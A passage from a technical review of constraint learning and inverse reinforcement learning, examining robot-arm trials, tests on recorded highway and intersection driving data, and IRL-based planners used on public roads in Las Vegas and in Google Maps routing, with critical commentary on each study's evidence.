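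The choice of coordinates partly explains this. The robot's state described the positions and angles of the gripper and the peg relative to the hole, so a condition on the peg's angle means the same thing however the hole is tilted. A rule learned in room coordinates would not have had this advantage. Cho and colleagues also gave every method in the simulated comparison hand-picked measurements related to the true rule.

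The ILCL paper describes its physical trial as qualitative. It does not report the number of attempts, the number of failures or a violation rate, and it does not test a comparison method on the arm. Even three successes in three attempts would be weak evidence. ILCL obeyed the rule in 37% of simulated peg insertions, and a robot with that success rate would succeed three times in a row about once in twenty.

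Inserting the peg also does not prove that the robot followed the rule, since two of the comparison methods earned high rewards on the peg task in simulation while breaking it. Cho and colleagues did not train another policy for the same four hours on the insertion reward alone, so it is unclear how much the learned rule contributed on the arm. The trial shows that a rule learned in simulation can be used on a real arm, but not how often this works.

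### A tray, a wall and a reward split in two

A learned constraint can encode part of the task. To limit this, Jang and colleagues' method splits the learned reward so that the task part explains as much of the behaviour as the hand-picked task features allow. For the tray, these features were the positions of the tray and the goal.

In a new task, the method imposes the remainder as a constraint with a new multiplier, much as Hugessen and colleagues propose for learned corrections. Jang and colleagues set the constraint's limit to the highest learned cost of any single step in the demonstrations. In the earlier example with small penalties on a permitted road, a per-step limit would allow twenty stretches as readily as ten.

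In simulation, the method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object that an object on the tray must not tilt by more than 15°. With new objects, it succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs and beat the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. To find out why, Jang and colleagues compared each learned constraint with the true task reward in 100 simple reaching environments. The new method's constraints had almost no correlation with the task reward, while the other methods' constraints correlated strongly with it, so they still contained parts of the old task.

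The tray experiment on the physical Panda arm used no simulation. Jang and colleagues trained a policy on the robot for six hours under the true 15° limit and used it to produce 16 demonstrations. They then trained the learning method on the robot for two hours. A camera tracked the tray and the object, and motor-driven wires put the object back within 17 seconds whenever it fell. The final test replaced the bar with a T-shaped object, which balances differently. It therefore tested whether the learned constraint transfers to different dynamics, but not whether it transfers from simulation to hardware.

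The wall experiment did move from simulation to a physical arm. In a two-dimensional simulator, the demonstrator kept the robot's tool between 9 and 11 cm from a curved wall. (The published formula swaps the two inequality signs, so taken literally, every distance violates it.) The constraint and the policy both came from simulation, and the arm then followed a 3D-printed wall while carrying a ball. Jang and colleagues report that both experiments succeeded, but they don't give the number of attempts or the violation rate. In both experiments, the demonstrator was a program that already had the rule built in.

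### Lane-following in Duckietown

Hugessen and colleagues first tested their simplified method only on simulated robots, then tried it on a small robot car in Duckietown, a learning environment for autonomous driving. In *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the known reward was for speed and the unknown rule was to stay in the right-hand lane. The demonstrations came from a simple steering program that could read the exact positions of the car and the lanes from the simulator.

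In simulation, a policy trained on a hand-designed reward and one trained by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, without a known reward, both stayed in the lane but hardly moved. A policy trained on speed alone drove well but often left the lane. Adding the learned constraint to the speed reward nearly doubled the time in the lane on the larger of two loops. With the constraint, the car still spent less time in its lane than it did under the two policies that hardly moved.

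Hugessen and colleagues took the policy from the best of three training runs on the small loop and tested it in a real car, on a track built to resemble that loop. They did nothing to prepare the policy for the change. The car made "a few successful turns around the real-world loop", but they report no measurements of distance or time in the lane. The policies from the other two runs might have done worse.

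This trial also provides little evidence about the constraint itself. The learned cost function shaped the policy during training, but the car ran only the finished policy. A policy trained by plain imitation might have transferred just as well, and Hugessen and colleagues did not test one on the car.

### Familiar robots, simulated results

Other studies feature well-known robots but have no measured hardware results. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) used models of a Kuka arm and a quadrotor. Their method assumes that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as path length. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, it treats an alternative that is better than the demonstration and respects the known limits as evidence that the alternative breaks an unknown one. It generates many such paths and searches for a forbidden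 region that contains at least one point of each and no point of any demonstration.

Chou and colleagues assume only that at least one step of an alternative was at fault, and they leave open which one until other paths identify it, whereas Zhang and colleagues penalise every step. Chou and colleagues can also check whether all, some or none of the regions that fit the data would forbid a given point. In the station example, some of those regions would forbid the farm tracks and others would not.

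The designer has to supply the shape of the region, or at least simple shapes to build it from. With the shape given as a box, seven computer-generated demonstrations were enough to recover limits on the position and angle of the Kuka arm's gripper almost exactly. Two demonstrations were enough for a limit on how fast the quadrotor may rotate. In another test, a person moved a simulated arm in virtual reality, and five of these less efficient demonstrations gave a region that was slightly too large. Chou and colleagues also selected demonstrations that were informative about the constraint, although in a simpler example the method still worked with random demonstrations when it had more data.

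Three later papers, all from 2020, extended the approach. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* applied it to a quadrotor carrying a delicate load through a city, and recovered 23 unknown numbers from six computer-generated demonstrations in 19.4 seconds. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* learned rules about order, such as visiting a mug before a coffee machine, and used them to plan in a new map. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* deals with a robot that cannot satisfy every constraint consistent with the data and still finish on time. Its planner chooses which possible constraints to satisfy, and the quadrotor in its example has sensors that detect violations.

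*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) removed the need to know the constraint's shape. The usual training loop treats everything the policy does as suspect, even where the demonstrator did the same. The paper's method treats the policy's states as unlabelled and marks as forbidden only those that lie far enough from every demonstrated state. The user has to choose the distance threshold, and the results are sensitive to it.

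All their measured results come from simulation, and one of them shows that a policy can be safe even when the constraint it learned is inaccurate. In a task with tall cylinders to avoid, one version of the method touched the forbidden region in only 0.15% of time steps. But only 42% of the region it had learned to forbid was actually forbidden, so the learned region was about 2.4 times too large. The robot could still reach its goal by going around, but it might have found no path if the goal had been between two cylinders.

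Peng and Billard also describe a robot that learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them when the starting points and goals changed. They don't report how many trials they ran or how many succeeded. Their controller provably keeps the robot out of the region it has learned to avoid, so the success mainly confirms that this region covered the cups.

### When a joystick looks like a rule

People often demonstrate tasks to physical robots through a device that can't do everything the robot can. Li and colleagues studied a controller that moves an arm along one axis at a time. To reach a cube that is ahead, to the left and below, the operator moves the arm forward, then sideways, then down, even though the arm could move there in a straight line.

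A constraint learner cannot distinguish a rule against moving diagonally from a controller that doesn't allow it. Given a known reward for speed, it would naturally infer a rule, as with the driver's unused shortcut, because moving diagonally would have been faster. More demonstrations would only strengthen the mistake, because every operator uses the same controller. Li and colleagues did not test constraint learning, but they showed that other methods copy the controller's limits.

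Their simplest test used a 19-by-19 grid. The demonstrator could move in four directions and needed 32 steps to reach the goal. The learner could also move diagonally, so it could get there in 24. Their method averaged 25.2 steps, while none of the imitation or IRL methods they compared it with did better than the demonstrator.

It does so by ignoring the demonstrator's actions and learning only how close each state is to the goal. If a demonstration takes $T$ steps, the state at step $t$ has the value $\delta^{T-t}$, where $\delta$ is slightly below 1, so the value rises towards 1 as the demonstrator nears the goal. The robot's reward is the increase in this value from one step to the next. Unfamiliar states would normally get a value near zero, which discourages shortcuts. But when the robot's own path leads from one familiar state to another, the method fills in values for the states between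 them.

For the physical trial, people used the one-axis controller to give 550 demonstrations in simulation. Li and colleagues also trained the policy in simulation, then transferred it to a WidowX arm. To make the transfer easier, they kept the gripper pointing down, used only three starting positions for the cube, and gave the policy the cube's coordinates instead of camera images. The policy picked up the cube in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a policy that copied the demonstrator's actions. Li and colleagues do not say how many attempts these times come from.

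A method that ignores the demonstrator's actions can miss real rules, because some rules limit the actions themselves. In one of Peng and Billard's simulations, a user wants an arm to move vertically at no more than 0.19 metres per second, although it can reach 0.58. Their method learned the user's speed limits from 30 demonstrations, and the resulting policy broke them in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the method of Anwar and colleagues. In two of Li and colleagues' simulated arm tasks, the demonstrator also moved slowly, at a tenth or a twentieth of the full range, but the correct behaviour was to move faster.

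The recordings in these two cases would look much alike. Both teams interpreted the slowness correctly because they had created it themselves. Li and colleagues mention safety as a reason laboratories restrict demonstrators, and a restriction imposed for safety may be what a robot should learn.

A description of the teaching device would help the method avoid mistaking the device's limits for rules. In Chou and colleagues' method, every alternative that scores better than the demonstration has to respect the limits that are already known. If an engineer adds "one axis at a time" to those limits, diagonal movements no longer count as something the operator could have done, so the method doesn't treat their absence as evidence of a rule. The engineer can remove the limit when the robot plans for itself. This works for a joystick, but it is harder when the limit is an awkward viewing angle or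 an operator's habit, because nobody has written those down.

### Rules that fit only one body

A robot's body can similarly distort what it learns. Even with perfect data, the learned constraint is the demonstrating robot's backward reachable tube. Physical trials of constraint learning have not measured this effect, but Huang and colleagues provide evidence from a related problem.

One study examined a robot arm whose gripper is already occupied, for example holding a cup of water while the forearm or wrist lifts the handle of a coffee machine. The comparison method learned from ten demonstrations per task how to position one chosen part of the arm, including its exact angle. It succeeded in 58% of attempts without a rule about the gripper, but in only 33% when the gripper also had to keep the cup upright or meet a similar requirement.

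In a test on recorded scenes, the planner found a complete plan for turning off a tap with the comparison method in 29 of 30 scenes without the rule, but in only 3 with it. With the method that Huang and colleagues developed, it found a plan in all 30 scenes, with or without the rule. The arm could therefore do the task while obeying the rule, but usually not while also reproducing the position and angle that the comparison method had learned.

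Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by considering the robot's body only in the last step. Their system learns where to press on the object, and from which direction, from ten recordings of a bare human hand. The vision-language model GPT-5.5 writes the constraint from the task description and a list of the objects in the scene. An optimiser then works out which part of the arm should make contact and how the joints should move, and rejects any plan that breaks the constraint.

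Each constraint either keeps an axis of the gripper within some angle of a given direction or keeps the gripper inside a region of space. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts with the constraint in force. Huang and colleagues used the xArm 7 for development and the Franka FR3 as a second arm, for which they changed only the optimiser's model of the robot.

| Task | Constraint | Comparison method, xArm 7 | New method, xArm 7 | New method, FR3 |
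|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open coffee machine | Hold cup upright | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Close cabinet | Hold plate level | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Turn off tap | Keep gripper above sink | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Press button | Stay within reach of a rope | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| All tasks | | 33% | 78% | 68% |

Both methods were tested at the same 40 object positions on the xArm. Only the new method succeeded at 19 of them, and only the other method succeeded at one, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods learned from different kinds of demonstrations, which may explain part of the gap. On the FR3, most of the shortfall came from the coffee machine, because the arm's thicker links had trouble fitting under the slim handle. The requirement to hold the cup upright did not need to change.

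Huang and colleagues also checked 100 generated constraints separately. They judged 94 correct and 6 too strict, and none was looser than the constraint they had used on the robot. When a constraint is too strict, the planner finds no plan and the robot does nothing, which is safer than acting under a constraint that is too loose. The check was fairly lenient about exact numbers. It accepted an angle limit within a factor of two of the reference, but the constraint also had to rule out a set of deliberately bad poses.

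This approach replaces constraint learning rather than improving it. It can enforce only what the description states or the language model adds, and only if one of the two forms can express it. A preference that people follow without mentioning, such as staying further away from glass than from metal, might appear in demonstrations but not in any description.

The success rates also do not measure what the gripper did during the movement, which a user would care about. An attempt counted as a success if the planner found a plan that met the constraint and the arm then completed the task. The planner considers positions and angles but not forces or the motion of objects. The cup's tilt limit was 25°, but a full cup can spill well before that, or with no tilt at all if the arm stops suddenly.

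## Tests on recorded human driving

In nearly all the robot trials, someone knew the rule before the learning began, but nobody knows exactly which rules people follow when they drive. Cameras have recorded thousands of ordinary drivers without settling this. Researchers have worked around the problem in different ways, and a reported violation rate means little unless the reader knows which method they used.

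### From a recording to a driving test

Most of the recordings come from drones or fixed cameras above a road, and software extracts each vehicle's position in every frame. To build a test, researchers pick a short piece of recording and let the learned policy drive one of the cars, usually called the ego car. All the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The run ends when the ego car reaches its destination, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time.

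Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, prefer such recordings to data from instrumented cars, because drivers who know they are being watched may drive differently. They used the HighD dataset, as did several of the other studies. It consists of 60 drone recordings from six places on German highways. On average, a recording covers 416 metres of road and each vehicle stays in view for about 14 seconds, so the tests cover short episodes rather than whole journeys.

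### Real traffic, invented rules

Liu and colleagues built the highway half of their benchmark by cutting the HighD recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. Each run uses a randomly chosen scenario and ego car, and the policy receives 76 numbers, such as the ego car's speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. The car has to reach the end of the road under one of two rules: stay at or below 40 metres per second (144 km/h), or keep at least 20 metres from other cars.

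As in the rest of the benchmark, the demonstrations came from a program trained to obey the rule, not from the human drivers in HighD. The test therefore combined real traffic with an artificial constraint. This gives the benchmark an exact standard that is independent of the methods under test, but the results don't show whether the methods can learn from people.

The table shows the results for the same four methods as in the simulated-robot half.

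| | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rule: violation rate | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Speed rule: feasible reward | −19 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Distance rule: violation rate | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |
| Distance rule: feasible reward | −17 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The penalty method broke both rules least often, but its car left the road far more often than the others, so it probably had little time to speed or tailgate. The other three methods' rewards varied so much from run to run (standard deviations of 10 or more) that small differences between them mean little. None of the methods prevented collisions well, especially under the distance rule. When Liu and colleagues imposed both rules at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

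Liu and colleagues chose a speed limit of 40 m/s and a minimum distance of 20 metres because a trained program could obey them in this traffic. They had first tried stricter limits, closer to what a driving instructor would recommend. With a speed limit of 30 or 35 m/s, many runs broke the limit immediately, because the ego car starts at the speed its human driver was doing. With a minimum distance of 40 or 60 metres, even the program that knew the rule drove poorly, since it learned to leave the road to keep its distance. At HighD's average speed of about 30 m/s, a car covers 20 metres in two-thirds of a second, a third of the usual recommended gap of two seconds.

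### Learning a following distance from people

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) did use the human trajectories in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. Their method learns a soft constraint with a training loop like that of Anwar and colleagues. After each round of policy training, it adjusts the cost function to raise the cost of all the policies found so far as much as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average total cost below a fixed limit. An occasional human lapse adds to that average without ruling out the constraint.

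The highway test used about 100 trajectories from one HighD scenario. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration, and the cost function received only the car's speed and the distance to the car in front. By choosing these inputs, the researchers had already decided that the rule concerned following distance. The method had to learn how the cost depended on speed and distance.

The learned constraint required faster cars to leave more room, which is sensible. The required distance between the centres of the two cars was 60 to 80 metres at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 metres close to 40 m/s, or three to four seconds of travel at either speed. Two comparison methods, including one by Anwar and colleagues, gave similar distances at low speed and longer ones at high speed.

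Gaurav and colleagues say they do not know the true constraint that the drivers were following, so they could not compute the error between the learned and true cost functions, as they could in their simulated environments. For the highway, they inspected plots and reported no violation rate. They preferred their own result because it gave a high cost to fewer of the states in which people had actually driven.

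Drivers may not actually follow a three-to-four-second rule. At 30 m/s, that gap is 90 to 120 metres, about five times the distance that the benchmark imposed on the same roads and well above the recommended two seconds. Siebinga and colleagues found that drivers in HighD were on average 1.05 seconds behind the car in front just as they moved into the left lane. The figures are not strictly comparable, because people close up before they overtake and the two studies measure distance slightly differently, but a driver who obeyed a three-second rule would rarely get that close. Long gaps may simply reflect light traffic, and the data cannot show whether a driver is keeping back or has nobody to catch up with.

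The second human dataset raises a different problem, because the learned constraint may not be a rule that drivers obey. Gaurav and colleagues used ExiD, a set of recordings from German highways, and selected about 1,000 trajectories in which a car changed lanes with no other vehicle nearby. The learned constraint limits sideways speed. Ten metres from the centre of the target lane, the car has to move towards it at 1 m/s or more, and at 2.5 metres it may move either way. This is a fair description of a lane change, but every selected trajectory was a completed lane change, which requires moving towards the target lane.

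The plots can reveal when a learned rule forbids something that people in the recordings regularly do, which probably means the rule forbids too much. This check doesn't catch rules that forbid too little, since even a rule that forbids nothing would pass.

### A violation rate of zero

A reported violation rate of 0.0% therefore needs a close look. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learn soft rules from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections, and test them on inD, on HighD and on the roundabout recordings of rounD. Their method learns a function $\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})$ that gives each step from one state to the next a score, with low scores for steps that resemble human driving. A planner then searches for a path on which every step satisfies

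$$\phi(s_t,s_{t+1})\le\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=0.05.$$

A soft-constraint violation is a time step at which $\phi$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The planner is set up to keep $\phi$ below $\epsilon$, and the evaluation checks whether it did. Since no part of this measure comes from outside the method, zero violations show that the planner kept to its constraint, but not that $\phi$ describes anything a human driver would recognise as a rule.

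The comparison methods also scored between 0.00% and 0.08%. On the second inD recording, the convex planner that DRIVE uses scored 0.08%, and a simple search method scored 0.00% although it broke the speed limit in 32% of time steps, so the score is not a demanding test. The published training formula may partly explain this. It rewards low values of $\phi$ on human steps but treats the term that should penalise low values everywhere else as a constant. If the formula is taken literally, the best fit is a $\phi$ of zero for every possible step, which no trajectory could violate.

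Geng and colleagues also report measures that do not depend on $\phi$, and the convex planner does less well on these. Its collision figure was 1.18% on the first inD recording, where two of the three comparison methods had no collisions, and 3.31% on the second. It was 4.70% on the roundabouts and 4.58% on the highway. The only speed limit they list is 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h. If it also applied in the highway test, where the planner exceeded the limit only 3.62% of the time, the planned cars mostly travelled at less than half the speed of the surrounding traffic.

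### Collisions as the yardstick

Two studies from Huawei's research laboratory in Canada rely on the fact that a collision can be defined without a learned score. *How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) extended Scobee and Sastry's idea to continuous traffic, learning from the US 101 highway portion of NGSIM, a set of fixed-camera recordings. For each recorded situation, a planner generates 91 candidate paths from seven sideways positions and 13 speeds, drops those that the current constraint forbids, and picks the best of the rest by smoothness, speed and lane position. If a step in this path looks unlike human driving, it becomes an example of what is forbidden. The human's own steps become examples of what is allowed, and a network learns to tell the two apart.

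A second network was trained to compress and then redraw pictures of the traffic around a car. It redraws familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its error measures how unlike human driving a scene looks. In one artificial scene with another car much too close, the redrawn picture left that car out.

With the final learned constraint, the planner's chosen path led to a collision in 0.5% of cases and left the road in 0.3%. In another 1.6%, the constraint ruled out all 91 candidate paths, leaving the planner with none to choose. Rezaee and Yadmellat call the constraint rather restrictive. They do not report how often the same planner crashes without it. The planner's other criteria already favour smooth driving near the middle of the lane, which may partly explain the low collision rate.

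*Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that proposes candidate trajectories and chooses trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $c(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}$. The team, which again included Rezaee, wanted to avoid the usual training loop, in which a policy has to practise in a simulator.

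This is the maximum-entropy model with an extra factor. The reward $r$ measures how closely a path resembles the human driver's, and $c$ ranges from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed), the reverse of a cost function. A planner that uses $r$ alone can give a high score to a path that stays close to the human's but hits something.

The network for $c$ learns from labeled candidates. Hand-written checks assign a 0 to any candidate that would end in a collision, go off the mapped road or leave the car stuck. The car counts as stuck only if it has stood still for some time and has a safe way to move, so waiting at a red light is allowed. The candidate closest to the human's path gets a 1, and the remaining candidates get no label.

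The method infers much less from people than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers wrote the three rules and the network learns to predict when a path will break them. For example, human drivers may keep further away from lorries than from cars, but none of the rules checks for this, so the preference can influence $c$ only through the single human-like path in each scene.

The tests used inD and TrafficJams, which contains recordings of congested highways. The policy drove each scenario from start to finish instead of planning once. The figures are averages over five training runs.

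| | inD: success | inD: collision | TrafficJams: success | TrafficJams: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60.3% | 29.6% | 61.7% | 36.9% |
| Collision rule only | 67.0% | 22.9% | 68.6% | 30.5% |
| All three rules | 69.2% | 24.6% | 67.8% | 27.1% |

The planner improves but still performs poorly, colliding in about a quarter of scenarios even with all three rules. Collisions are counted regardless of what $c$ predicted, so the measure is independent of the network's output. But the training labels record the same kind of event, so the test shows how well the network learned the rules it was given. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues compare their planner only with the version that has no constraint, arguing that other constraint learners need an accurate simulator. A planner that predicts where the other cars will go and runs the collision check directly would also have been a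 useful comparison.

The two studies tested their methods under different conditions, so the 0.5% in the first and the 24.6% in the second are not evidence that the older method is safer. Rezaee and Yadmellat checked one short plan at a time on a highway. In the later study, a small error in one plan changed the starting point for the next, and the inD scenes were intersections without traffic lights.

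### The Delft validation study

The most thorough check against human behaviour concerns a learned reward. Siebinga and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, examined interaction-aware controllers, which choose a self-driving car's actions by predicting how nearby drivers will respond. The predictions come from a driver model, which some research teams had learned from human driving with IRL. According to Siebinga and colleagues, none of the teams that proposed such controllers had properly validated the model on natural driving. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model of one of the first such controllers and tested it on natural driving.

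The model assumes that a driver maximises

$$R=\theta_1\phi_{\text{speed}}+\theta_2\phi_{\text{lane}}+\theta_3\phi_{\text{road}}+\theta_4\phi_{\text{collision}}.$$

The $\phi$ terms are fixed functions that measure, in order, deviation from the preferred speed and closeness to the middle of a lane, the edge of the road and another vehicle. The designer chooses the shape of each function, and IRL finds the weights $\theta$ for each driver. The study is relevant to constraint learning because the collision term is a penalty that acts as a soft constraint.

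Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the HighD recordings. They left out lane changes to the right because German law requires drivers to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward doesn't represent that law. They then fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases (41%). In 97% of these, it tended strongly towards rewarding the driver for *not* driving at the preferred speed, which they had set to the driver's highest recorded speed.

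Second, they put each of the 3,279 fitted models back in the scene it had learned from, at the same starting position, and compared its manoeuvre with the human driver's. They stress that this was a best case. Each model had already been fitted to the manoeuvre it was compared with, and it was given the future paths of all the neighbouring cars.

| What the model did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
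| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The 18.1% of cases where the model stayed in its lane may be acceptable, since a reasonable driver could have done the same. The 41.7% where it collided or left the road are clear failures, because none of the human drivers did either. If the failed fits are included, the model reproduced the lane change in fewer than a quarter of the original 5,581 cases.

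Third, they examined how the model carried out the manoeuvres it got right, using the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the one in front if both kept their speed. When crossing into the left lane, human drivers had an average inverse time to collision of 0.19 per second (roughly five seconds to collision), compared with 0.47 for the model (roughly two seconds). The average time gap was 1.05 seconds for people and 0.85 for the model. When the model stayed in its lane, it tended to close in on the car in front, whereas human drivers drift back and forth around a preferred distance.

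Siebinga and colleagues then watched individual runs to find out why. The model could not explain some manoeuvres. For example, a driver may squeeze into a slow left lane to get past a lorry much further ahead. The model's planning horizon was only a fifth of a second, about six metres at highway speed, so it included the drawback of moving close to other cars but not the later benefit of passing the lorry.

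The other cause matters more for constraint learning. The collision term treats a fixed zone around each vehicle as costly. Human drivers who change lanes in traffic often enter that zone, because they judge risk by relative speed as well as distance. IRL can fit this behavior only by giving the collision term a low weight. In the replay, the model still loses a little reward by moving into the occupied lane, so it stays in its own lane, but the weight is too low to keep it from hitting the car in front.

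A wrong description of the rule nearly erased a real constraint here, whereas a wrong model of the demonstrator produced nonexistent constraints in the gridworld experiments. Siebinga and colleagues point out that more data would not have solved the problem, because the fault lies in the shape of the collision term, not its weight. They recommend terms based on time to collision, which research on human drivers supports.

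The study is limited because each model learned from a single lane change. The very short planning horizon, chosen to keep the calculation manageable and to match the earlier work, may also account for some of the crashes. The model wasn't connected to a controller, so how much harm its predictions would do in a car is unknown. But the test doesn't need a list of the constraints that drivers obey, only a record of what they did and whether the model crashed. It can detect only gross violations and departures from the human's manoeuvre, so it would miss a model that broke a subtler rule of courtesy.

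### Recorded cars do not react

A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the ego car does. Suppose the human in a recording drove at 30 m/s with another car 25 metres behind at the same speed. If the learned policy drives at 25 m/s instead, the car behind closes the gap in five seconds and hits it. A real driver would have slowed down or changed lanes. The test records a collision even though the policy's only mistake was to drive more slowly than the human did.

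Replay can also make a policy look better than it is, and these errors are harder to notice. The recorded drivers were reacting to the human who drove the ego car. If one of them braked to let that human in, the opening appears in every replay, even if the policy did nothing to ask for it. And a policy that cuts in so sharply that a real driver would have to brake hard isn't penalized as long as the two cars don't touch. Many of the unwritten rules of driving concern these effects on other people, so replay is weakest at testing the rules that constraint learning would be most useful for.

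Rezaee and Yadmellat defend replay by arguing that a trained policy should drive much as the human did, so other drivers' recorded reactions should still be roughly right. This is reasonable for a good policy but fails for a bad one, and the test is supposed to tell them apart. They accept that the argument weakens as the ego car drifts from the recorded path, which is why they evaluated single plans and did not let the policy keep driving. Liu and colleagues describe their highway environment as stochastic because each run draws a new scenario from a varied population of drivers. That adds variety between runs, but within a run no other driver responds to the ego car.

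Simulated drivers can react, but they require a driver model, and Siebinga and colleagues note that the models commonly used for this have mostly not been validated on natural driving either. Other researchers have had volunteers drive the surrounding car, typically in a computer simulation seen from above. Those volunteers react, but they feel no acceleration and risk no injury, so they may leave smaller gaps than they would on a road.

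## Learned objectives in use on public roads

On a public road, other drivers react, and a planner's mistakes can hurt people. There are two detailed published accounts of objectives learned by IRL and then used on public roads. One objective scored a test car's driving on the Las Vegas Strip, and the other is used to choose routes in Google Maps. In both systems, IRL learned people's preferences, while the hard limits came from engineers or map data.

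### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner they built at the self-driving car company Motional. It works in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 paths along the planned route, with accelerations from −5 m/s² (a hard brake) to 1.5 m/s².
2. A hand-written safety filter discards the dangerous ones.
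3. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The filter assumes that the other vehicles brake hard, at 3.5 m/s², and that the car follows the proposed path for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². It discards the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres. This rule is a rough, hand-written version of the backward reachable tube. To adapt the filter to a heavier vehicle, an engineer can change the braking figure, whereas a learned tube would need new demonstrations.

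Only the score is learned. It uses the maximum-entropy formula, but the sum $Z$ runs over only the candidate paths, so it is easy to compute exactly. The network has about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs are hand-designed measurements, such as the time to collision, the distance to the car ahead and how closely the path keeps to the speed limit. The data came from skilled drivers in Las Vegas and consisted of 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total. Phan-Minh and colleagues used three-fifths of the data for training. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic.

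The researchers also used a hand-written check in training, and the learned score's safety depends partly on it. For each scene, they used the check to remove candidates that might be unsafe, then trained the network to prefer the remaining candidate closest to the human's path. When they skipped this removal, the collision rate in replayed traffic rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles without any such takeover. The operator also had to take control in construction zones, at bus stops and when yielding to emergency vehicles. These runs are too short to show that the filter helped, because a car that averaged two takeovers per 8.8 miles would still get through 6.9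 miles without one about a fifth of the time.

### A longer test of the same planner

In *TreeIRL*, another paper from Motional, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested DriveIRL over longer distances, with and without the filter. They compared it with two planners based on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones. A hand-written reward guides the search, with penalties for collisions, small gaps and abrupt changes of speed. The first planner follows the best sequence it finds. The second, TreeIRL, keeps 100 sequences and selects the most human-like one using a network trained by IRL on 1,360 hours of human driving.

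All four planners drove Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver. Tomov and colleagues report miles per event, and the counts in the table are calculated from those figures.

| | Search only | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
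| Takeovers to avoid hitting a car ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Takeovers at traffic lights | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Takeovers after another car cut in | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | over 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |

The filter was designed to prevent takeovers to avoid a car ahead, and these fell from 25 to 1, even over a longer distance. The improvement at traffic lights was small enough to be due to chance, and the filter described in 2022 checks only the distance to other vehicles. A hand-written rule like this filter can also be too cautious, as learned constraints often are. The test team reported slow driving twice as often with the filter. Tomov and colleagues explain that once the filter has removed the paths that seem dangerous, there may be no comfortable one left.

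The best evidence for the learned part comes from comparing TreeIRL with search alone. Adding the learned score more than doubled the distance between takeovers and made reports of jerky driving nearly five times rarer. The score therefore contributed to safety as well as comfort, although the hand-written search had already narrowed the choice to reasonable paths.

Tomov and colleagues report that TreeIRL is close to two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That holds for takeovers to avoid a car ahead, but for all safety takeovers the ratio is about 12.5. They also consider the new results consistent with the 2022 test, although DriveIRL without the filter needed a takeover every 1.4 miles in the new test and every 4.4 miles in 2022. The filtered version's 2022 result, 6.9 miles without a takeover, is easier to reconcile with its new rate of one per 6.8 miles. At that rate, a car has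 a 36% chance of driving that far without a takeover.

Simulation had shown a much smaller difference between the planners. In 717 difficult scenes with replayed traffic, DriveIRL hit something in front in 5% and TreeIRL in 3%. Part of the gap comes from counting takeovers, which safety drivers make when the car's behaviour looks dangerous. When Tomov and colleagues re-simulated the takeovers, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers still reflect what a passenger would experience. The road test covered only lane following, and even TreeIRL's 17.9 miles between takeovers is far below what a driverless car would need.

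### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published use of IRL on roads, which suggests routes like the ones people take but does not control a vehicle. The method treats the world's road network as a decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next one. IRL learns a reward for every turn, and an ordinary graph search then finds the best route to any destination.

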